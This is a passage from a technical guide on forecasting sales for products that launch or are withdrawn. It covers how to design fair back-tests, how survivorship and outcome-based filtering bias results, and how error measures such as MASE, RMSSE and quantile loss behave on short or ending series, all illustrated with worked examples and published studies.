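Both forecasts are too low at first and then too high, and both exceed the number of kettles available. Updating the forecast to 600 a week after the first week would make it worse, since the remaining 400 kettles would run out in less than five days at that rate. Sales halve in the second week only because half the shops have sold out. A manager who mistook this for weak demand might cut the price again unnecessarily.

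A better forecast multiplies the number of shops with stock by the expected sales per shop at the clearance price, and counts no further sales at a shop once its stock runs out. Past clearances can supply the price effect if the forecaster lines them up by weeks since the price cut, uses only shops that still had stock, and records the size of the discount. If shops can transfer kettles to one another, the calculation must include those transfers. Customers who find an empty shelf may buy another kettle, and the forecasts for the other items should include those sales.

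Some buyers stock up when they hear that an item will be withdrawn. Suppose 300 people each buy a pack of the same vacuum-cleaner bag every three months, so that the shop sells 100 packs a month. If each of them buys two extra packs before the bag is withdrawn, the shop could sell another 600. These sales add to the shop's total, if it has enough stock, because the buyers could not have bought those packs later.

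When a maker will keep supplying a part, early purchases replace later ones and do not add to total demand. In the last-time-buy example, suppose garages hear that production is ending and order 60 parts next month instead of the expected 19. If they are only buying early, their remaining need after that order falls from 362 parts to about 302. A decline model that used 60 as the new monthly level would forecast about 1,085 more parts. The maker should therefore ask its largest customers how much stock they hold before it places the final order.

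## Choosing which series and dates enter a test

Forecasters compare methods by repeating past forecasts and checking them against what happened. In a panel with turnover, today's range is the wrong list of items for such a test, though it is the most convenient. Suppose the kettle shop, at the end of 2026, wants to test the forecasts it could have made at the end of June. Its range is now kettles A, B and D, but in June it was A, B and C. A test on today's range would leave out kettle C, whose sales fell and then stopped after June.

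### Rebuilding the list at every origin

On a changing panel, a rolling-origin test needs a new list of items at each origin:

1. Fix the origins before looking at any results, and spread them over the seasons.
2. At each origin, list the items on sale that day and any launches already announced, using status records as they stood then.
3. Apply any eligibility rule, such as a minimum history, using only data from before the origin.
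4. Fit the models on that earlier data, and recalculate every scale, seasonal pattern and grouping from it too.
5. Forecast every item on the list. If a method gives no forecast for an item, record the item and the reason.
6. Keep items that end within the horizon, with sales of zero after the end.
7. Compare the methods on the same items and origins.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that a test needs several origins, because the errors from a single one may reflect a particular season, such as Christmas. It also distinguishes refitting a model from updating it, which means only giving it new observations as inputs. If the forecaster trains a large global model before the first origin and then only updates it, the test is still fair, although the model has not trained on any item launched since then. Training one model on the whole panel would be unfair, because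 the model would already have learned from the sales it has to forecast.

The forecaster should choose methods and settings on an earlier set of forecast origins and keep a later set for the final comparison. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends freezing all these choices before the final period, then reporting any excluded origins and missing outcomes. Results from the two periods can differ. At shop level and above, the average of Iyer and Dabbeeru's two main models was more accurate than either model alone on eight of nine data sets. In the periods held out of every final run, the average was the most accurate on only three of eight.

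Widely spaced forecast origins can miss short-lived items. If origins are 13 weeks apart, an item sold for eight weeks has a 62 per cent chance (8/13) of being on sale at one of them, while an item sold for two years is on sale at eight. To test forecasts for new items, the forecaster can instead set origins by each item's age, for example at launch and four and eight weeks later, still using only data from before each origin.

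### Holding out dates, series or both

A test of a global model can hold back later dates, whole series, or both.

| Left out of training | What the test can establish |
|---|---|
| Later dates of every series | Accuracy on items the model already knows |
| Some series, but no dates | Whether patterns carry over to other items, with the test period partly given away |
| Some series, and later dates of all the others | Future accuracy on items that were not in the training data |

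Leaving the test series out of the training data is not enough, because other series can reveal what happened in the test period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. A model forecast metro journeys after training on data for buses, roads and trains, but not the metro. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period and 248 when the data ran through it.

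Meyer and colleagues found a similar effect when only a few of the training series were related to the test series. They trained a small network on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. Up to the start of May, extending the seven indices through 2020 cut the average error from about 217 to 190. After that, the two versions were equally accurate. To rule out such leaks, they recommend testing only on dates after the last training date of every model compared.

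The best way to choose a model depends on whether new series will arrive. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) compared ways of choosing among ten kinds of neural network on 11 data sets. They hid 30 per cent of the series until the final test, which covered the last observations of every series. Choosing the network by its accuracy on later dates of series it had trained on led to an average scaled error of 0.883, while choosing it by a single split that held out both series and dates led to 0.858. When the final test included no new series, the first method did better, with an error of 0.849 against 0.864.

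The advantage with new series is less general than it looks from the averages, because nearly three quarters of it came from one data set of 21 weather series. The split by series and dates still did better on six of the other ten data sets. Holding out only dates gave the closest estimate of the final error, missing by 0.109 on average, compared with 0.141 for the single split. A forecaster could therefore use one test to choose a model and another to estimate its accuracy.

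The "new" series in this experiment had long histories, as held-out series usually do. To imitate a cold start, the forecaster also has to hide those histories or set the forecast origin at the launch.

### Items that end during the test

Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 10 a week for each of 100 items over the next ten weeks. Eighty items continue to sell 10 a week, and the other 20 end after five weeks.

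| | Forecast | Sales | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 items that continued | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0% |
| 20 items that ended | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| All 100 items | 10,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

A test on the survivors shows no bias, but the sales forecast for the whole shop was 11 per cent too high. The error is worse at longer horizons. In the last five weeks, the forecast was 1,000 a week and sales were 800, so the forecast was 25 per cent too high.

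Testing only on survivors can also lead the shop to choose the wrong method. Suppose a second method allows for endings and forecasts weekly sales of 10 per item in the first five weeks and 8 in the last five. Its total of 9,000 for all items is exactly right. But for the 80 survivors it forecasts 7,200 against sales of 8,000, so it seems to be 10 per cent too low.

The same mistake can happen by accident if the sales table has no rows after an item ends, because software that matches forecasts to sales may drop the unmatched forecasts. In the example, that would remove 1,000 units of forecast and make the bias disappear. An item's training history should stop at its withdrawal, but its test record should contain zeros from then until the end of the horizon.

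The one exception is when a forecaster wants to know how much an item would sell if the shop kept offering it. Sales in the weeks after a withdrawal don't measure this, so the forecaster has to leave those weeks out of the test and report that the results are conditional on the item staying on sale.

Survivorship matters more as the horizon grows. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) forecasts a company's sales growth from the past growth of similar companies, using data on 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019. The last column below shows how much a forecast would overstate total sales if it assumed that every company would do as well as the survivors. The calculation assumes that the missing companies were of average size and that their sales fell to zero.

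| Years ahead | Companies surviving in the data | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.25% | 3% |
| 3 | 89.61% | 12% |
| 5 | 76.12% | 31% |
| 10 | 48.20% | 107% |

Theising and colleagues used only outcomes known when each forecast was made. But a company without later sales figures cannot enter the comparison group, so their ten-year forecasts describe growth among companies that last ten years. If half of the survivors exceed some growth rate, only about 24 per cent of all the companies both survive and exceed it. The true error would be smaller than this difference suggests, because a company can leave the data through a takeover while its sales continue under another name.

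### Grouping by facts known at the origin

Any group or filter in a test should depend only on facts known at the forecast origin. Selecting items by their outcomes also selects them by their forecast errors, which makes even a perfect forecast look biased.

*You should not always have known better*, from the planning-software company Blue Yonder, gives the example of a T-shirt that sells 5 a day on average, with random Poisson variation, and has a constant forecast of 5. Sales average 3.0 on the days when it sells fewer than 5, so the forecast seems too high, and 7.3 on the days when it sells more than 5, so the forecast seems too low. Grouping days by their forecast avoids this, because sales on all the days with a forecast of 5 should average 5. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, adds that items with no sales in a period were always over-forecast, since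 no forecast can be below zero.

Selecting by outcome can also reward a bad forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated an ideal forecast and one that was deliberately 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecast and 2.51 for the higher one. Over only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the ideal forecast and 1.16 for the higher one. Testing a method for detecting endings only on items that ended would favour a method that classifies every item as ended. A better test takes all the items with, for example, a 30 per cent predicted chance of ending and checks whether about 30 per cent of them ended.

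The table applies the rule to some common filters.

| Filter | Known at the origin? | What it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| A year of history before the origin | Yes | New items |
| Some sales in the three months before the origin | Yes | Quiet items, some of them still active |
| Present in both the training and test periods | No | Launches and endings |
| A complete life cycle | No | Long-lived items |
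| High sales in the test period | No | Items that declined or ended |
| Never out of stock in the test period | No | Periods of high demand |

Requiring a minimum history is legitimate, but it can exclude the items a forecaster wants to know about. *Application of Facebook's Prophet Algorithm for Successful Sales Forecasting* (2020) advises that if a product has enough history to make a forecast but not to test it, the client should be told that the forecast's accuracy is unknown.

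Published studies often use the test period to filter series. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) keeps only series present in both the training and test sets where a test set is available. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) keeps only series with median daily sales above five that are also among the 500 best sellers, measured over the test periods and the 100 days before them. This left 221 series from Walmart, 287 from Favorita and 193 from a third retailer. The paper's reason, that a stockout is hard to tell from a lack of demand without stock records, is sensible. But applying the same thresholds only to the 100 days before each forecast origin would have served this purpose without using the outcomes.

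Some accuracy measures require excluding certain test windows. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested how well pretrained models predict which periods will have sales. Their measure needs at least one period with sales and one without, so they excluded every test window that contained only zeros. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether a method can recognise when an item will have no sales over the whole forecast horizon, as happens once the item has ended.

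Leaving out the weeks when a product sold out can make a correct demand forecast look too high. Suppose demand for a kettle averages 4 a week, with Poisson variation, and the shop starts each week with 5 in stock. In the weeks when the kettle doesn't sell out, sales average only 2.8, because demand was low in those weeks, so a correct forecast of 4 would seem 45 per cent too high. Keeping every week helps, but sales then average 3.6, still below demand. Blue Yonder's *Forecasting evaluation pitfalls* recommends using the demand forecast and the available stock to calculate expected sales, then comparing those with actual sales. In its example, predicted demand averaged 17.84, but expected sales averaged 14.35 and actual sales 14.66, so the forecast was nearly right.

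### Forecasts whose outcome is still open

Testing only on items with complete life cycles favours those that ended early. Suppose a shop launches 20 items at the start of every quarter for three years. Half of them last four quarters and half last ten. At the end of the third year, 90 of the short-lived items have ended but only 30 of the long-lived ones. The average complete life is therefore 5.5 quarters, although the true average is 7. All 60 items launched at least ten quarters ago have ended, so keeping only those gives the correct average.

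*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes the same bias in probability forecasts. Suppose that, at the start of 2026, a forecaster gives each of 100 items a 20 per cent chance of ending by the end of 2027, and ten have ended by the end of 2026. If the forecaster scores only those ten, 20 per cent looks far too low because every scored item has ended. Counting the other 90 as survivors would make it look too high, because they still have a year in which they could end.

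Lehmann's remedy is to score only forecasts whose deadline has passed, even if some of the others already have an outcome. In data from the forecasting website Metaculus, 35 of 2,018 events had already happened although their deadlines were still in the future. Including them raised the observed frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

Another option is to forecast each item's chance of ending in each period separately, so that the first year's probabilities can be tested after one year. The results should not be grouped by how long the items eventually lasted. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that grouping forecasts by the time until the event makes even a perfect forecaster look wrong within each group.

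### When a method declines to forecast

A method can seem accurate because it forecasts only the easy items. Suppose a shop sells 60 established items and 40 new ones. One method forecasts only the established items, with an average error of 2.0. Another forecasts all 100, with average errors of 2.2 on the established items and 5.0 on the new ones, or 3.32 overall. The shop still has to order the new items, so the first method needs a fallback for them. If the fallback has an average error of 6.0, the combined error is 3.6, which is worse than the second method's 3.32.

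A fair report therefore gives each method's errors on the items that every method could forecast, its errors on the full list with a fallback, and the number of items it declined. The declined items' share of sales is also useful, since 40 new items may make up a small or large part of the business.

### The marketplace study

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) tests how much such choices matter at the authors' employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. The data give the monthly value of work completed for each of 5,779 buyers from January 2021 to July 2026.

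The company's own method takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth, so the system requires 13 months of history. About 2,200 buyers reached that threshold, and 1,887 had reached it by at least one of the test's origins. The test of individual buyers therefore left out 3,892 buyers, or two thirds of the total. The rule uses only facts known at each origin, and Islam and Mohammed report the counts, but the resulting ranking can't be used to choose a method for cold starts.

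They forecast six months ahead from each of eight origins, spaced three months apart, which gave 11,516 combinations of buyer and origin. At each origin, they retrained the five global models and reclassified the buyers' demand patterns using only earlier data. The table ranks the main groups among the 25 methods by average scaled error (RMSSE).

| Type of method | Rank | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
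| Global neural networks | DeepAR 1, N-HiTS 2 | 0.806 |
| Pretrained models | TimesFM 2.5 3, Moirai 2.0 4, FlowState 6, Chronos-2 8, Chronos-Bolt 15, Chronos T5-Large 20 | 0.831 |
| Intermittent-demand methods | IMAPA 5, TSB 9, SBA 12, Croston 13 | 0.838 |
| Global tree models | CatBoost 16, XGBoost 17, LightGBM 18 | 0.901 |
| The company's own method | 23 | 1.090 |

A simple weighted average that emphasises the last few months came seventh, ahead of Chronos-2. Nineteen of the other 24 methods were significantly better than the company's own. But on the marketplace's total, the company's method came second of 19, and none was significantly better.

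Buyers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7 per cent of its average level, compared with 32 per cent for the median buyer. Almost any seasonal method can forecast such a smooth series. The two tests also used different methods, origins and error measures, but with the same 19 methods and eight origins in both tests, the company's method still came second on the total and 17th on individual buyers.

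The two tests also covered different buyers, since the total includes those left out of the individual test. This can't explain the reversal, because Islam and Mohammed also divided all 5,779 buyers into groups by size and forecast each group's total. The company's method ranked second of 19 with one group, 14th with five and 16th with 625. On the M5 retail data, a similar method ranked first of seven on the total and last on individual items in individual shops.

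The order at the top of the table is less certain. DeepAR and N-HiTS needed more history than some buyers had, so their average errors cover only 10,341 of the 11,516 combinations. On the combinations that every method could forecast, IMAPA had the best average rank at 10.33, followed by TimesFM 2.5 at 10.43 and DeepAR at 10.44. These gaps are too small to separate the three. N-HiTS was best for smooth demand, IMAPA for intermittent demand and DeepAR for the other two demand patterns.

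A further test covered the company's rule for choosing methods, which averages the three that have done best on a buyer's earlier origins. The rule needs at least three such origins, which left 5,832 combinations. The company's own method had an error of 0.946 on these, compared with 1.090 under the looser history requirement, so the stricter requirement probably selected easier cases. The rule reduced the error to 0.724, closing 55 per cent of the gap to the 0.540 that choosing the best single method with hindsight would have given. Using DeepAR for every buyer, with the company's own method as a fallback, closed 52 per cent, so most of the gain came from replacing the company's own method rather than from choosing separately for each buyer.

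## Scoring forecasts for series that are short or that end

Two forecasters can test the same methods on the same items and dates but rank the methods differently because they use different error measures. Most error measures work best on a long series that continues throughout the test, and can mislead when a series has just begun or ends during the test.

### Three ways to count the weeks after an end

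Suppose an item sells 10 a week for the first four weeks of an eight-week horizon and then ends. The forecaster can leave out the last four weeks, count them as zero sales, or score the ending as a forecast of its own. A common score for such a forecast is the Brier score, the average over all weeks of

$$(p_t-a_t)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the forecast probability that the item is active in week $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 if it is active and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent every week always scores 0.25.

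| Forecast | MAE, active weeks only | MAE, with zeros | Root mean squared error, with zeros | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every week, certain to continue | 0 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 every week, certain to continue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 while active, with a 50% chance of ending after week four | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.125 |

Leaving out the last four weeks makes 10 a perfect forecast. When those weeks are included as zeros, the forecasts of 10 and 5 tie on mean absolute error, and 5 has the lower squared error. The Brier score shows that both missed the ending, and the error in the active weeks shows that only the forecast of 10 had the right sales rate. The third forecast does best because it allows for an ending without lowering the sales rate.

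The right treatment depends on the decision:

- Leaving the weeks out suits a decision about whether to keep selling an item, because it measures demand while the item is on sale.
- Counting zeros suits orders and budgets, because unsold stock costs the same whatever the reason for the missing sales.
- Scoring the ending separately suits a decision about when to stop reordering. It also shows whether to improve the sales forecast or the ending forecast, but it needs reliable end dates.

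If the shop set the end date before the forecast origin, the ending does not need to be predicted. Scoring forecasts against the zeros after that date tests only whether the forecasting system used the date.

### Medians and means

The tie at 5 occurs because the item sold in exactly half of the weeks, which makes every number from 0 to 10 a median of the outcomes. The median minimises absolute error, so any constant forecast in that range has the same mean absolute error. Squared error is minimised by the mean, which is 5. If the item had ended after week three, the median would be 0, and a forecast of zero would have the lowest absolute error of any constant forecast even though the item sold 30 units.

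When a series may have ended, the best forecast depends on how error is measured. If an item sells 10 a week while active and has probability $s$ of being active, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 10 when $s$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is $10s$, which falls gradually as an ending becomes more likely.

Slow sellers have median sales of zero even when they are certain to continue. For an item that sells one unit in 30 per cent of weeks, a forecast of 0 has a mean absolute error of 0.30, while the correct average of 0.3 has an error of 0.42. Squared error favours the correct average, with a root mean squared error of 0.46 against 0.55 for the zero forecast. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) notes that a flat zero forecast often has the lowest absolute error for highly intermittent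 demand. Iyer and Dabbeeru used the mean forecasts from TimesFM because its median forecasts fell well below the M5 totals.

The choice of error measure can reverse a ranking of methods. When Kislinskii and Hameed forecast 12 months of demand for the RAF spare parts, the tree model CatBoost had the lowest mean absolute error of seven single methods, at 1.93 against 2.28 for the next best. On scaled squared error (RMSSE) it came sixth, because it was usually close but occasionally very wrong. Rounding the forecasts to whole numbers also changed the scores, reducing TSB's RMSSE over three months from 0.456 to 0.409. But rounding turns every forecast below 0.5 into zero, so a shop that ordered the rounded quantity each month would never order the slowest-selling items.

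The medians of individual items also do not generally add up to the median of their total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two items with the same skewed distribution of sales, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.68. The medians add up to 3.36, but average total sales are 4, and the median of the total is 3.67 if the items are independent. Squared error is therefore the better choice when item forecasts have to add up to a category total.

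### Percentage errors and zeros

Much commercial software avoids undefined percentage errors by skipping weeks with zero sales, as *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) points out. In the example above, this would give the forecast of 10 a perfect score, even though no one chose to exclude the weeks after the end. When Ebrahim and colleagues calculated percentage errors for their simulated series, every intermittent series dropped out of the comparison.

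The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. If actual sales are zero, any forecast above zero gets the maximum error of 200 per cent, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* explains. A method that lowered its forecast to 0.1 after sales ended would score no better than one still forecasting 10.

### When the scale of a scaled error fails

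Scaled errors avoid dividing by individual sales figures. They divide by the naive forecast's error on the item's own history, which is the average change from one period to the next. For a history of $n$ periods and a horizon of $h$, the mean absolute scaled error is

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

and the version with squared errors is

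$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

With three or four observations, the denominator is calculated from only two or three changes. The table shows the scores for a forecast that is wrong by 2 units every week.

| Sales history | Average change | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
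| 2, 0, 1, 6 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | No finite value | No finite value |
| 3 | None | Undefined | Undefined |

Sales in the fourth week alone can change the MASE from 2.00 to 0.75, even though the forecast errors are identical. The denominator can also be zero. If an item's sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 a week, there is about an 11 per cent chance that sales are the same in each of its first three weeks, and a MASE scaled on those weeks is then undefined.

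Growth after a launch inflates the scale. An item that sells 10, 40, 70 and then 100 units has an average change of 30, so a later error of 15 scores only 0.5. If sales then settle and change by about 5 a week, the same error would score 3 on a scale taken from the settled period.

An ending can have the opposite effect. Suppose weekly sales of the item that sold 10 a week had previously changed by only 0.5 on average. The forecast of 10 would have a MASE of 5/0.5 = 10, as much as ten ordinary items that score 1 each combined. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that, after a sudden change, a method can score above 1 and still beat the naive forecast over the test period.

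### M5's rule and its weights

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that the contest used RMSSE because the goal was to forecast average sales, and absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero. RMSSE includes only the periods after an item's first sale in its denominator, because many products launched after the data began.

An item that launched eight weeks ago and has alternated between 10 and 14 sales a week has a scale of 4. If its history also included 44 weeks of zeros before the launch, the scale would drop to about 2.0 and the RMSSE would nearly double. M5's rule prevents that, but it does not help an item with two weeks of sales.

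M5 then weighted each series by its revenue over the 28 days before the forecast. An item that had launched a week earlier would get about a quarter of the weight it would have had after 28 days of sales at the same rate, and an item with no sales yet would get none. An item that ended the day after the forecast would keep its full weight. The overall score therefore reflects unexpected endings much more than cold starts. It also gives equal weight to 12 levels of aggregation, so forecasts for individual items in individual shops account for only a twelfth of it.

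### Replacing a scale that does not work

Some researchers change the benchmark. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) normally scales errors by those of a seasonal naive forecast, but uses a plain naive forecast for solar data with at most 44 weeks of history, which is less than one yearly cycle. This removes the need for a full seasonal cycle, but doesn't solve the problem of a history with only three observations.

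Chin and colleagues divided each part's forecast error by the error of a simple benchmark over the same six months. The benchmark repeated the part's average demand from the three months before the forecast. When the benchmark had no error, they left the part's error unscaled. This would happen with any part that had no demand in either those three months or the six-month test, such as one whose demand had already ended. The average therefore mixes ratios with errors in units, so one forecast frozen at 30 units could outweigh dozens of ordinary parts. Chin and colleagues report that their rankings were stable under different scales.

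A pooled scale, which divides the errors for every item by the same average change, is usually safer. Suppose three new kettles have weekly sales changes of 2 and 1 for the first, 0 and 0 for the second, and 1 and 3 for the third. The average change is 7/6, or about 1.17, so an error of 2 units scores 1.71 for any of them, including the kettle whose sales never changed. The items should have similar sales levels, because otherwise the largest sellers will have the most influence on the overall score.

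Excluding items without a usable scale would drop many of the newest ones. *Phorecaster365* (2026), the pharmaceutical design by Kazemzadeh and Naderi, requires forecasters to report undefined scores and the items they affect, rather than replace the scores with an arbitrary constant.

### Pooled and per-series averages

As with quantile losses, a forecaster can either divide the total error by total sales or average the items' percentage errors. Suppose an established kettle sells 100 units with an error of 10, and a new one sells 2 with an error of 2. The first method gives an error of about 12%, and the second gives 55%.

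| | Pooled error | Average of the two percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 11.8% | 55% |
| Error on the new kettle halved | 10.8% | 30% |

A much better forecast for the new kettle hardly changes the pooled error, so pooling suits budgeting. Janssens and colleagues chose a per-series average because it is better for testing how well a method handles cold starts.

The per-series version fails when an item sells nothing over the whole test, because it divides by the item's own total, which is zero. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2026) left out 1,749 of 28,495 M5 series because they had no sales in a seven-day test window or too little history for its neural networks. Pooling keeps items with no test sales in the calculation, so forecasting sales for an item that has ended still counts as an error.

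Rankings can depend on whether scores are averaged per part or pooled. In Chin and colleagues' test, the weighted moving average came first on the per-part average, and TimesFM came eighth with a score of 1.04. On the pooled score, TimesFM came first with 0.83. The pooled comparison also covered more parts, so the scoring method may not explain the whole change in ranking.

### Scoring the total that remains

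For a last-time buy, only the total matters. The item in the opening example sold 40 units in eight weeks. A forecast of 5 a week totals 40, while 10 a week totals 80, so a shop placing a single order would prefer the forecast of 5. A shop that reorders every week would, if it used the same forecast, be 5 units short in the first week.

Goldsmith and Sachs therefore compare each part's total remaining demand, $D_i$, with its total forecast, $F_i$, and average the percentage errors over $K$ parts:

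$$\frac{100\%}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{D_i-F_i}{D_i}\right|$$

The absolute percentage error in total remaining demand is undefined for a part whose demand has already ended, and it favours low forecasts. Suppose remaining demand is equally likely to be 50 or 200. A forecast of 50 has an expected error of 37.5 per cent, while a forecast of 125, the average, has an expected error of 94 per cent. Yet an order of 50 would leave the company 150 parts short half the time. Scoring forecasts by the costs of shortages and leftover stock avoids this problem, as does using a quantile loss on the total.

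When a forecast declines gradually after a series ends, its average error depends on the length of the test. If the forecast starts at 2 units and falls by 10% each week, its average error is 1.3 units over the first ten weeks after the last sale and 0.2 units over the first hundred. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* therefore uses cumulative errors, which do not shrink as the test gets longer.

### Quantiles that allow for an ending

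A quantile forecast can include both possibilities, that the item has ended and that it is still selling. If $s$ is the probability that it is active and $G(y)$ is the probability of selling $y$ or fewer while active, the combined probability of selling $y$ or fewer is

$$F(y)=(1-s)+s\,G(y)$$

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an item's sales have ended, and that otherwise its weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. The last column shows a common shortcut, a single Poisson distribution with the correct overall mean of 6.

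| Quantile | Certainly active | 40% chance of having ended | Poisson with mean 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

A shop that stocked 9 units because of the shortcut would run short 54 per cent of the time if the item was still active. The quantile loss at the 0.9 quantile penalises this by weighting each unit short nine times as heavily as each unit left over. If the item sells 12, the loss is 0.1 for a forecast of 13 and 2.7 for a forecast of 9. If the item has ended and sells none, the losses are 1.3 and 0.9.

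Calibration needs more care because many outcomes are exactly zero. In the example, the correct 0.1 quantile is zero, but sales are at or below zero 40 per cent of the time, so a perfect forecast seems badly calibrated. Averaged over the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, the gaps at the lowest four alone add 0.067 to the calibration error. TMAML's calibration errors on Favorita were between 0.024 and 0.065 once items had some history. Differences of that size are hard to interpret if many sales figures are zero.

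One remedy is the randomised probability integral transform. For each outcome, the forecaster draws a random number from the range of cumulative probability that the forecast gave to that outcome. In the example, zero sales get a number between 0 and 0.4, and sales of 9 get one between $F(8)$ and $F(9)$. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A forecast of which series will end can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 items end each quarter. Giving every item a 5 per cent chance of ending is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.048, but it does not help the shop decide which items to stop ordering. A forecast that correctly gives 100 items a 32 per cent chance and the rest 2 per cent is also calibrated, and has a better score of 0.039.

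### A table for reporting results

A single average can hide poor forecasts for new or ending items, so a report should show results separately by item age and by what the shop knew about endings at the forecast origin. It should also include a baseline that can forecast every item, such as the item's past quantiles, or its category's figures if it has no history. The results below are invented and cover 1,000 items over eight weeks. Relative error is the method's root mean squared error divided by the baseline's, with sales counted as zero after an item ends.

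| Group at the forecast origin | Items | Sales | Forecast too high by | Relative error | Items at or below the 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All items** | 1,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 0.95 | 90% |
| Not yet launched | 20 | 400 | 40% | 0.95 | 85% |
| 1 to 12 weeks old | 80 | 1,600 | 15% | 0.84 | 80% |
| 13 to 52 weeks old | 200 | 6,000 | 5% | 0.89 | 88% |
| Over 52 weeks old | 700 | 22,000 | 1% | 0.97 | 92% |
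| End date announced | 50 | 600 | 5% | 0.50 | 92% |
| No announcement, unusually long gap in sales | 150 | 400 | 118% | 1.10 | 96% |
| No announcement, selling normally | 800 | 29,000 | 2% | 0.99 | 89% |

The method beats the baseline overall and seems well calibrated. But for items with an unusually long gap in sales, it forecasts more than twice what they sell and does worse than the baseline, so the shop should use the baseline for those items until the method handles endings better. The 0.9 quantile is too low for items up to 12 weeks old, since sales exceed it 20 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. That group has only 80 items, so the forecaster should check the result at other origins before raising the safety stock.
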